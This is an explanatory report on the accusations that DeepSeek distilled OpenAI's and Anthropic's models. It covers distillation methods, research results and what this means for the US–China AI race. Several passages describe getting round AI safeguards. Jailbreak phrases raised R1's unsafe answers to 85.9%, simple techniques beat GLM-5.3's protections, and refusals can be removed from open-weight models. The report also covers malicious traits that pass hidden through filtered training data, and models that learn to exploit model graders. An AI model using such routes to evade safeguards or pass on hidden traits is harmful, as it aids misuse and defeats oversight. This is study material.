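# The distillation accusations against DeepSeek and the value of an American lead in AI

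## What did OpenAI accuse DeepSeek of, and why did it matter to the race with China?

In January 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its AI models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, Google and three US security agencies have since made similar accusations, which by late 2026 covered most of the leading Chinese developers. The dispute is partly commercial, but it also bears on policy because American companies and officials often defend the speed of AI development by arguing that China will take the lead if they slow down. Whether that argument holds depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models.

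### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek started inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Such a model consists of numbers called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models at the time.

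DeepSeek also put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800, a weaker version of the H100, for the Chinese market to satisfy US export rules. Nearly all of the chip-hours, 2.664 million, went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another 119,000 went into extending the length of text the model can handle, and only 5,000 into post-training, in which it learns to answer questions and follow instructions.

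This sum covers only the rent for V3's final training run. DeepSeek said plainly that it had left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took the sum for the cost of building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The run was still cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta with comparable or worse results, which took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chips, about eleven times as many. The paper also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and that DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's problem was never money but the American ban on shipping advanced chips.

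The second model, R1, followed in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before its final answer it writes a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, in which it tries approaches and checks them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek took the base version of V3 and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Correct answers earned a reward, and training strengthened whatever had produced them. An experimental precursor, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate at this stage, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On DeepSeek's account, the reasoning came mostly from trial and error. But that account covers only the training DeepSeek added to the base version of V3, which could already have learned from other companies' models if their answers were in its pre-training text.

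The obvious comparison was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which OpenAI had released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users and kept the model on its own servers. DeepSeek showed R1's traces and published its parameters, so anyone could download the model and run it. That makes R1 an open-weight model, though newspapers mostly called it "open-source".

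By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot had reached the top of Apple's list of free apps. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a loss of close to $600 billion, the largest any US company had suffered in one day, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) put the loss across technology stocks at almost $1 trillion. Investors feared that if a good model cost a few million dollars, the world might not need so many of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia regained almost 9% the next day.

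### What OpenAI said and what it withheld

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first called the new competitor "legitimately invigorating". But by Wednesday 29 January, the company had told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), Report's reprint of the newspaper's article.

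In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek, for example, openly used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, which it then gave away. The practice is uncontroversial when the developer owns the teacher or has the owner's permission.

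OpenAI accused DeepSeek of collecting answers from its models and using them as training material. Besides the ChatGPT website, OpenAI sells access through an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers around the clock and in bulk. The customer gets text and never the model itself, so OpenAI was not accusing DeepSeek of stealing a copy of GPT-4 or o1. Accusers now call such use of a model's answers adversarial distillation, meaning distillation without the provider's permission, usually through disguised accounts.

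Distillation becomes an offence against a provider when it breaks the provider's terms of service, the contract that users accept when they sign up. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) barred users from extracting output automatically, getting around limits on the number of requests, or using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The company's *Business terms* put a similar ban on business customers, and the clause on competing models remains in OpenAI's current terms of use. Breaking such a contract is different from stealing intellectual property, but people used the two descriptions almost interchangeably in the last week of January 2025.

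OpenAI's own wording was cautious, and it changed. Its first, general statement said that Chinese companies "and others" were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies". *Chinese firms 'distilling' US AI models to create rival products, warns OpenAI*, a Guardian article reprinted in the Zimbabwe Independent, pointed out that this statement did not name DeepSeek. OpenAI named DeepSeek in a second statement, reported in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), in which a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more.

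OpenAI shared no evidence that week and declined to give details when the Financial Times asked. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, got the same answer. OpenAI did not say which of its models had been the teacher, whether the student was V3 or R1, how many answers DeepSeek had taken, or how much they had helped. Anonymous sources told reporters a little more, mainly that Microsoft had noticed suspicious traffic the previous autumn. DeepSeek did not reply to the Financial Times, which had approached it during the lunar new year holiday.

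The strongest claim came from outside OpenAI. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News on the Tuesday that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", and that it was "possible" this amounted to theft of intellectual property. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reports no evidence from him for either statement. A White House official had therefore asserted as fact, or nearly so, what OpenAI described as indications under review. Sacks may have seen more than he could disclose, or he may have been repeating in firmer words what the company had told him, so his interview by itself adds little to OpenAI's claim.

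One quick reply was that the practice is widespread. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics very commonly train on the answers of commercial models. OpenAI had paid people to teach its models which answers humans prefer, and anyone who trains on those models' answers gets "this human feedback step for free". Gupta would not have been surprised if DeepSeek had done it too. If V3 did learn from OpenAI's answers, OpenAI paid part of the cost of making it, and the $5.6 million doesn't include that part.

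The other reply was that OpenAI was in no position to complain, since it had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission and was fighting lawsuits from The New York Times and others over it. 404 Media made the point in its headline, *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us*. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek copied, or on what follows for the United States if it did.

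### The case against slowing down alone

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering proposals for a national AI plan. In the letter, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, described DeepSeek's R1 as at best on par with several US models, but noteworthy as a gauge of the competition with a Chinese Communist Party determined to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that America was still ahead, but DeepSeek showed "that our lead is not wide and is narrowing".

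Several of the letter's requests depend on that sentence. American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane counted such laws among China's advantages, because a state can enforce them on American companies far more easily than on Chinese ones. He asked the federal government to shield developers from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary partnership in which federal agencies could test their models. He cited SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. On copyright, he wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not.

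Lehane objected to burdens that fall on only one side, not to safety work itself, and he wanted to keep the controls on chip exports to China. People often apply the same reasoning to a company that considers delaying a model for more safety testing. A developer or country practises unilateral restraint when it slows or limits its own AI work for safety and its rivals have not agreed to do the same. The simplest argument against this starts with two rivals building a technology that is dangerous and gives power to whoever has the best version. The rival slightly ahead slows down to be careful, and the other passes it. The first side has then given up its lead for very little safety, because the danger remains and a government it trusts less, which may well take less care, now controls the most capable systems.

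The argument against a pause depends on three premises. The American lead must be thin, since the United States could pause without losing a large one. Chinese leadership must be worse than American leadership, which OpenAI and the White House both assumed. And China must be able to keep its pace when the United States slows down. People seldom state this last premise, perhaps because it seems too obvious, but distillation puts it in doubt. A student model learns from a teacher model's answers, so if DeepSeek's progress depended on the answers of American models, slower American progress would mean slower Chinese progress as well. Lehane never mentions distillation in his letter, although OpenAI had made its accusation only six weeks earlier.

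### Measuring a lead

"Lead" has two meanings here. A lead in time is the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader has now. Sacks used this sense when he told Fox News that the United States was three to six months ahead. He had noted that R1 was roughly comparable to o1, "which came out about four months ago". He was counting from the o1 preview in September, and the gap is under two months if counted from the full version in December.

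Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a longer estimate. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* quotes him as writing that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older". He added that it had spent a good deal less money, though the difference was nowhere near as large as people were suggesting. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* also called many of the claims about the threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". Estimates made within one week ranged from three months to ten, so none of them deserves much weight as a measurement.

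A lead in capability is the gap between each side's best models at a given moment, measured on a common scale such as test scores. Suppose, for example, that the best American models gain 10 points a year and the best Chinese models trail them by six months. The gap is then 5 points. If both sides double their speed and the delay stays at six months, the gap grows to 10 points. A country can therefore widen its lead in capability while its lead in time stays the same. Which of the two matters depends on what the lead is for.

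### An accusation that cuts both ways

If DeepSeek had not benefited from OpenAI's work, then a Chinese company with weaker chips and a modest budget had come within months of the American frontier by its own skill, and there was every reason to expect it to keep improving and perhaps overtake the American companies. Lehane described China as this kind of competitor in his letter.

If OpenAI was right and the copying mattered a great deal, China looks less able than it did in the week of the stock market fall. DeepSeek would be a fast follower, a developer that matches the leader soon afterwards and at lower cost by learning from what the leader has shown or released. Such a company can close a gap quickly, but it is harder to see how it would pull ahead by copying, because once it caught up it would have nobody more advanced to copy. That makes the prospect of China overtaking the United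 States less alarming. It also makes an American lead harder to keep, since rivals could learn from every model that an American company puts on sale, and the money the company spent on developing it first would partly pay for their progress.

OpenAI and Sacks wanted to develop AI faster and to guard the models better, and they did not treat these aims as conflicting. In one interview, Sacks called for more data centres and predicted that American companies would soon take steps against distillation and so slow down the "copycat models". OpenAI said it already chose carefully which frontier capabilities to include in the models it released. But a company has limited staff, chips and management attention, and a model it holds back for security earns nothing, so at some point it has to put one aim ahead of the other.

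The premise that imitation is easy can support two rival conclusions. The first is that racing ahead is pointless. Any lead the United States gains through speed disappears within months, and the follower speeds up and slows down with the leader. That makes the usual case against unilateral restraint much weaker, because American developers could take more care without China overtaking them. The second conclusion is that the lead is worth having, but speed is the wrong way to protect it. On this view, the effort should go into security and into restrictions on who may use a model, which of its features they may use and what it reveals, so that the advantage stays with the side that developed it. The two sides disagree about whether developers and governments can stop enough of the copying to matter.

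## How does one model learn from another's answers, and what does it pick up?

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The three researchers, then at Google, wanted copies of their own large models that would take less computing power to run. They trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large one, called the teacher, or the average prediction of several. Because they owned the teacher, they could inspect it freely. A company that collects answers through another company's API sees far less of the teacher and has to compensate by collecting many answers and writing its prompts carefully.

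### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A model that labels photographs gives every possible label a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, such as "BMW". But a trained model also gives small probabilities to the wrong labels. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a model that sees a BMW gives the label "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one far larger than it gives "carrot". A student model trained to match these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

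The difficulty is that the informative probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i and qᵢ is the resulting probability. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. Suppose the scores are 10 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and about 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the second and third probabilities are now large enough to affect what the student learns.

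Training then adjusts the student to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1 − w) · T² · [ −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ ] + w · [ −log q′(c) ]

The first bracket compares the teacher's softened probabilities p with the student's softened probabilities q at the same temperature, and is smallest when the two match. The second uses the correct label c, where the developer knows it, and the student's ordinary probability q′ for that label at T = 1. The weight w sets the balance between the two brackets. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight than the teacher. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

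Softening also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² corrects for this. The derivative of the first bracket with respect to the student's score zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. At high temperatures, if each model's scores average zero, qᵢ − pᵢ shrinks to roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT), where vᵢ is the teacher's score and N is the number of labels. The derivative is therefore about (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²), and multiplying by T² cancels the T² in the denominator. At these temperatures, training therefore moves each of the student's scores towards the teacher's.

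Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned from the teacher's probabilities which images of other digits looked a little like a 3. In a speech recognition system, a single student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

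### When only text comes back

A language model also assigns probabilities, in its case to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, point out that the customer of an API typically cannot see these probabilities, only the tokens that the teacher picked. The simplest way to use those tokens is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on examples of questions and good answers. For a question x and a teacher's answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

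L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This loss adds up how improbable the student found each token in the answer, given everything before it. It resembles the second bracket in the 2015 formula, with the teacher's choice in place of the correct label. A single answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities. But if a distiller samples many answers, the tokens appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and the average loss approaches the comparison that Hinton and colleagues made directly at T = 1. Many samples can therefore make up for some of the information the API hides, which is one reason accusers look for very large numbers of similar requests.

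To create a training example, the distiller might take a problem from a collection with published answers, such as finding the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 5. It sends the problem to the teacher and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The teacher writes that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 to the power of 100 leaves the same remainder as 2 to the power of 100. The remainders for successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1. A script compares this with the published answer and keeps the text because they match; it would have discarded a text with a wrong answer. The training record contains the problem and the teacher's full text.

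During training, the student reads the problem and the teacher's text up to some point and predicts the next token. If the teacher wrote "repeat" and the student had given that word a probability of 0.2, the loss for the word is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the word more likely, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69. One record changes the student very little, but after many thousands, it tends to simplify a problem first and look for a pattern, including on problems that weren't in the records.

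The student learns this only if the record contains the reasoning. A record with only the question and the answer 1 would teach it to guess. That makes reasoning traces the most valuable output for a distiller. OpenAI hid o1's, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, reports that one academic group took the reasoning summaries it received from o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, and prompted the model to expand them into something like the full chain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek did something similar by asking Anthropic's Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Text obtained this way is a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from how the teacher actually reached its answer. It may still be good enough for training, since the student can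 learn from any path that leads to the right result.

### The teacher as grader

A distiller can also have the student write the answers and the teacher grade them, then use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning that produced R1's reasoning, a program checked whether an answer was right. No program can check whether a letter is tactful or an analysis is thorough, but a strong language model can grade those qualities.

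The method of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how marks turn into training. The student writes a group of answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 16), each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a student model writes four drafts of a letter and a teacher model grades them 4, 6, 6 and 8 points. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the drafts' advantages, which are their distances from the mean in standard deviations, are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the tokens of the last draft more probable and those of the first less probable. The teacher has supplied only the four scores, so there is no text that anyone could later recognise as the teacher's.

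Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, with marking schemes written into the requests, and that other distillers asked Claude to invent tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it used its own model, V3, as a grader. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference to train a separate model that scores helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a model trained for long against another model's marks learns to score well without answering well, so DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage. A stronger grader should be harder to exploit in this way, which would explain why a developer might want to use a rival's best model.

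### What imitation could and couldn't do in 2023

Early evidence suggested there was little to worry about. In 2023 several academic groups trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and said the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that claim. They trained base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of it came from conversations that users had published on the web, so the group could gather it without using OpenAI's API.

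The students copied ChatGPT's style. After training, the student used a list 81% of the time when ChatGPT did, up from 13%, and it wrote in the same authoritative tone even though it was often wrong. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it imitated ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their origin rated about 70% of the student's as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but human raters without expert knowledge or much time missed the errors.

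More imitation data of the same kind didn't help, but a bigger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues explained that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring out that knowledge in a useful form. Their imitation data was around a thousand times smaller than a pre-training set, so it could not supply the knowledge the base model lacked. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When the group trained the same model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's.

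### What the students of R1 and o1 learned

Those results came from small base models and from answers that mostly lacked long reasoning. DeepSeek's experiments, a year and a half later, used better base models and R1's complete traces. DeepSeek generated about 800,000 samples with R1 and used them for supervised fine-tuning of six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. These models received no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1* as percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

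| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
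| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

A model trained on R1's answers scored more than 25 percentage points higher in mathematics and 7 points higher in science than a model of the same size trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error). The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of distillation because it leaves out what DeepSeek spent on R1. It also comes from a single company, and a better recipe for reinforcement learning might narrow the gap. Still, it is the clearest public measurement of how much a follower can save when someone else has already worked out how to solve the problems.

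Trial and error works without a teacher, though less well in small models. DeepSeek first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, without success. As the answers grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves. It had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. Reinforcement learning brought this model to 22.3% on the mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions. A distilled Qwen model of the same size reached 55.5%.

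Academic researchers imitated OpenAI's o1 before R1 appeared. Huang, Zou and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published their results in *O1 Replication Journey* in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1's preview. They had to coax the reasoning out of o1-mini. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model already good at mathematics, and selected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. To get the model used to the format, they first fine-tuned it on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed. They then fine-tuned it on "tens of thousands" of distilled reasoning chains. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 competition, one more than o1-preview.

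The abstract presents this result as outperforming o1-preview, but a margin of one problem out of 30 could easily be luck. The result does show how accessible the method was to a university group. The comparison gives no score for the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the chains contributed. o1-preview was also probably the wrong model to compare against. *Scaling of Search and Learning* notes that the group had distilled o1-mini, which solved 21 of the 30 problems.

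Huang and colleagues also tested the effect outside mathematics. They chose about 5,000 of the chains in which the teacher reflects on and corrects its own work, and added Chinese translations, for a total of 10,750 examples. They then trained a different model on them, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its scores for the quality of its open-ended answers rose, on one set of questions from 77.2 to 87.2, and it became a little better at resisting false suggestions from the user. Its factual knowledge did not improve, and on one Chinese test of general facts its score fell from 69.1 to 62.7. This matches the Berkeley finding quite well, in that the student picked up a way of working while its knowledge stayed about the same or declined.

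### The student's base and the teacher's ceiling

All six of DeepSeek's student models trained on the same 800,000 samples, so the differences in their mathematics scores, which range from 28.9% to 72.6%, come from the base models. Size explains most of the differences, but the quality of the earlier training also matters, since the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better in mathematics than the Llama model with 70 billion. Reasoning habits fit into a small model more easily than knowledge does. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower in science, where a model has to know things.

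A developer that wants to reach the frontier by distillation needs a base model close to the frontier, and it has to pay for that itself, as DeepSeek did with V3's pre-training. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitation fails when the gap between base and teacher is large, but they also concluded that if two developers have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour. The failures they found should not reassure American companies much about DeepSeek, because the gap between V3's base and the models it allegedly learned from was not large.

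In the published results, students that only imitate their teachers perform somewhat worse than them. None of DeepSeek's six students beat R1 on any of the three tests, the Shanghai student trailed o1-mini by 8 problems, and the 2015 digit network made 7 more errors than its teacher. Huang and colleagues regard this as a built-in limit and worry that researchers who rely on distillation will stop looking for methods of their own.

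This limit is not strict, though. R1 solves 79.8% of the competition problems at the first attempt, but with 64 attempts at each, it solves 90% of them at least once. Someone who can check the answers can therefore collect correct solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong, and train the student only on those the teacher got right. Having the teacher grade answers also loosens the limit, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A developer can also follow imitation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for its small students, although it expected substantial gains, but used it for R1 itself. An early version of R1 that had trained on a few thousand examples of well-written reasoning scored 59.0% in mathematics, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%.

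So a distiller could surpass its teacher, but the steps that might get it there are the ones any leading developer has to take: large-scale reinforcement learning and a stronger base model. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits may still require both. Copying answers gets a follower near the frontier cheaply, but going further costs it roughly as much as it costs everyone else.

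### Do safeguards come along?

American companies train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, for example. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous capabilities spread without many of the protections. This is the part of the complaint that matters beyond Anthropic's business. But Anthropic presents no test of the claim, and the results of relevant experiments are more complicated.

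Part of the claim is true almost by definition. Some of a provider's safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and staff who close suspicious accounts, sit outside the model, so a student model can't learn them from its answers. But a student can learn the refusals that a provider has trained into the model, because those are answers too. Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT and found that the more of its output they used, the less toxic these models' answers became. The published conversations in the training data included ChatGPT's refusals, and the models learned to decline in the same way.

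Whether refusals carry over depends mostly on what the distiller asks for. A developer that wants reasoning or coding skills sends mathematics problems and programming tasks, which no well-behaved model refuses, so the resulting data contains almost no refusals. The Shanghai group tested the model trained on 10,750 mathematical examples with 600 questions from three safety tests. Its share of safe answers fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, or by about eight answers. On one test it fell from 92% to 86.5%, and on another it rose slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that high-quality reasoning data can erode safety a little if it contains no safety training. However, the safeguards that eroded were the ones Alibaba had given the student, not the teacher's.

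The erosion there was small, and a developer can repair it. DeepSeek reports that it labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and used the labels for a safety reward in R1's training. It is debatable how well that worked. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 risky questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, against 17.6% for V3, 22.0% for GPT-4o and 9.0% for o1. When the testers added standard phrases meant to trick a model into complying, R1's rate rose to 85.9%. With DeepSeek's external filter on, it was 4.3%, but people who download R1 get the model without the filter. R1 is not a clean test of Anthropic's claim, because whether it descends from American models is in dispute.

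A distiller can also choose which attitudes to copy and which to replace. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from these topics. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to build its own safeguards, for purposes Anthropic would not share.

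### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up its teacher's character in a way that doesn't depend on what the answers say. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student on what remained. In the fuller account, published in Nature the following April as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), students named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

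Bad traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which earlier work had shown makes a model malicious in general. They had it generate numbers and removed 34 with ugly associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, at least ten times as often as the control models. Students trained instead on reasoning traces for school mathematics did so about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder, even though a filter had removed every wrong answer and every sign of malice from the traces. The rate for the controls was less than 1%.

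Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share an origin, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen could not reliably do so. A proof in the paper helps explain why: if two networks start from identical parameters and one takes a small training step, training the other to imitate its output on any data moves the second network's parameters in a direction that agrees with that step. This guarantee doesn't hold when the starting parameters differ, because matching the same outputs then requires different parameter changes. If the effect occurred in every distillation, no filter could stop a copied model from inheriting its teacher's values, which would be the opposite of what Anthropic warned.

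The effect also looks more fragile than it first did. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, a popular shortcut in fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. The user sets the size of the correction with a number called the rank. In their experiments with open-weight models, traits passed only at suitable ranks, and not at all when they fine-tuned every parameter. The opening instructions mattered too. A Qwen model that had learned a liking for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it got the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it got none, against 8.9% for an untrained model. Nief and colleagues could not check OpenAI's models, where the original effect was strongest, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

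If a Chinese developer trains its own base model on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, the model therefore probably won't pick up traits, good or bad, that aren't visible in those answers. This hidden transfer matters much more to a company that distils its own models into their successors. The Chinese student picks up only as much of the teacher's caution as the collected texts openly show, and the distiller chooses which texts to collect.

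### GLM-5.3 and the missing lock

The most prominent recent case of a capable model with weak protection is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete cyberattacks on its own, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. They write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its protections 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes directly with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated the model's cyber capabilities highly in its own assessment, published twelve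 days earlier.

According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's parameters.

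The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 in its original form refuses about as often as Anthropic's models do. Its refusals are easy to get around, however. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, anyone with the skill and the hardware can also alter it so that it rarely refuses. Screening and monitoring do nothing to stop someone who runs the model on their own machines.

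None of this depends on how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3. A model loses its protection when its parameters are made public, even if the company built it entirely from its own research. A distilled model could have filters as strict as Claude's if it stayed on its developer's servers. Anthropic's concern is sound to the extent that distillation can help a capability reach developers who then release it openly.

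## How strong is the evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models?

The accusation combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that accounts tied to DeepSeek gathered answers from American models in bulk. The second is that DeepSeek used those answers to train its own models. The third is that DeepSeek's models would have been clearly worse, later or more expensive without the answers.

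American companies can observe the collection of their models' outputs on their own servers, and by 2026 they had described it in convincing detail. Training happens on DeepSeek's computers, so outsiders have to infer whether DeepSeek trained on those outputs from what the accounts collecting them requested. The evidence that the outputs improved DeepSeek's models is the weakest, especially for the original V3 and R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025.

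### Suspicious traffic in late 2024

The earliest evidence comes from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and a major investor. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers noticed in the autumn of 2024 that people they believed "may be linked to DeepSeek" were taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API. Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the matter was confidential. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* adds that both companies investigated the accounts and blocked them.

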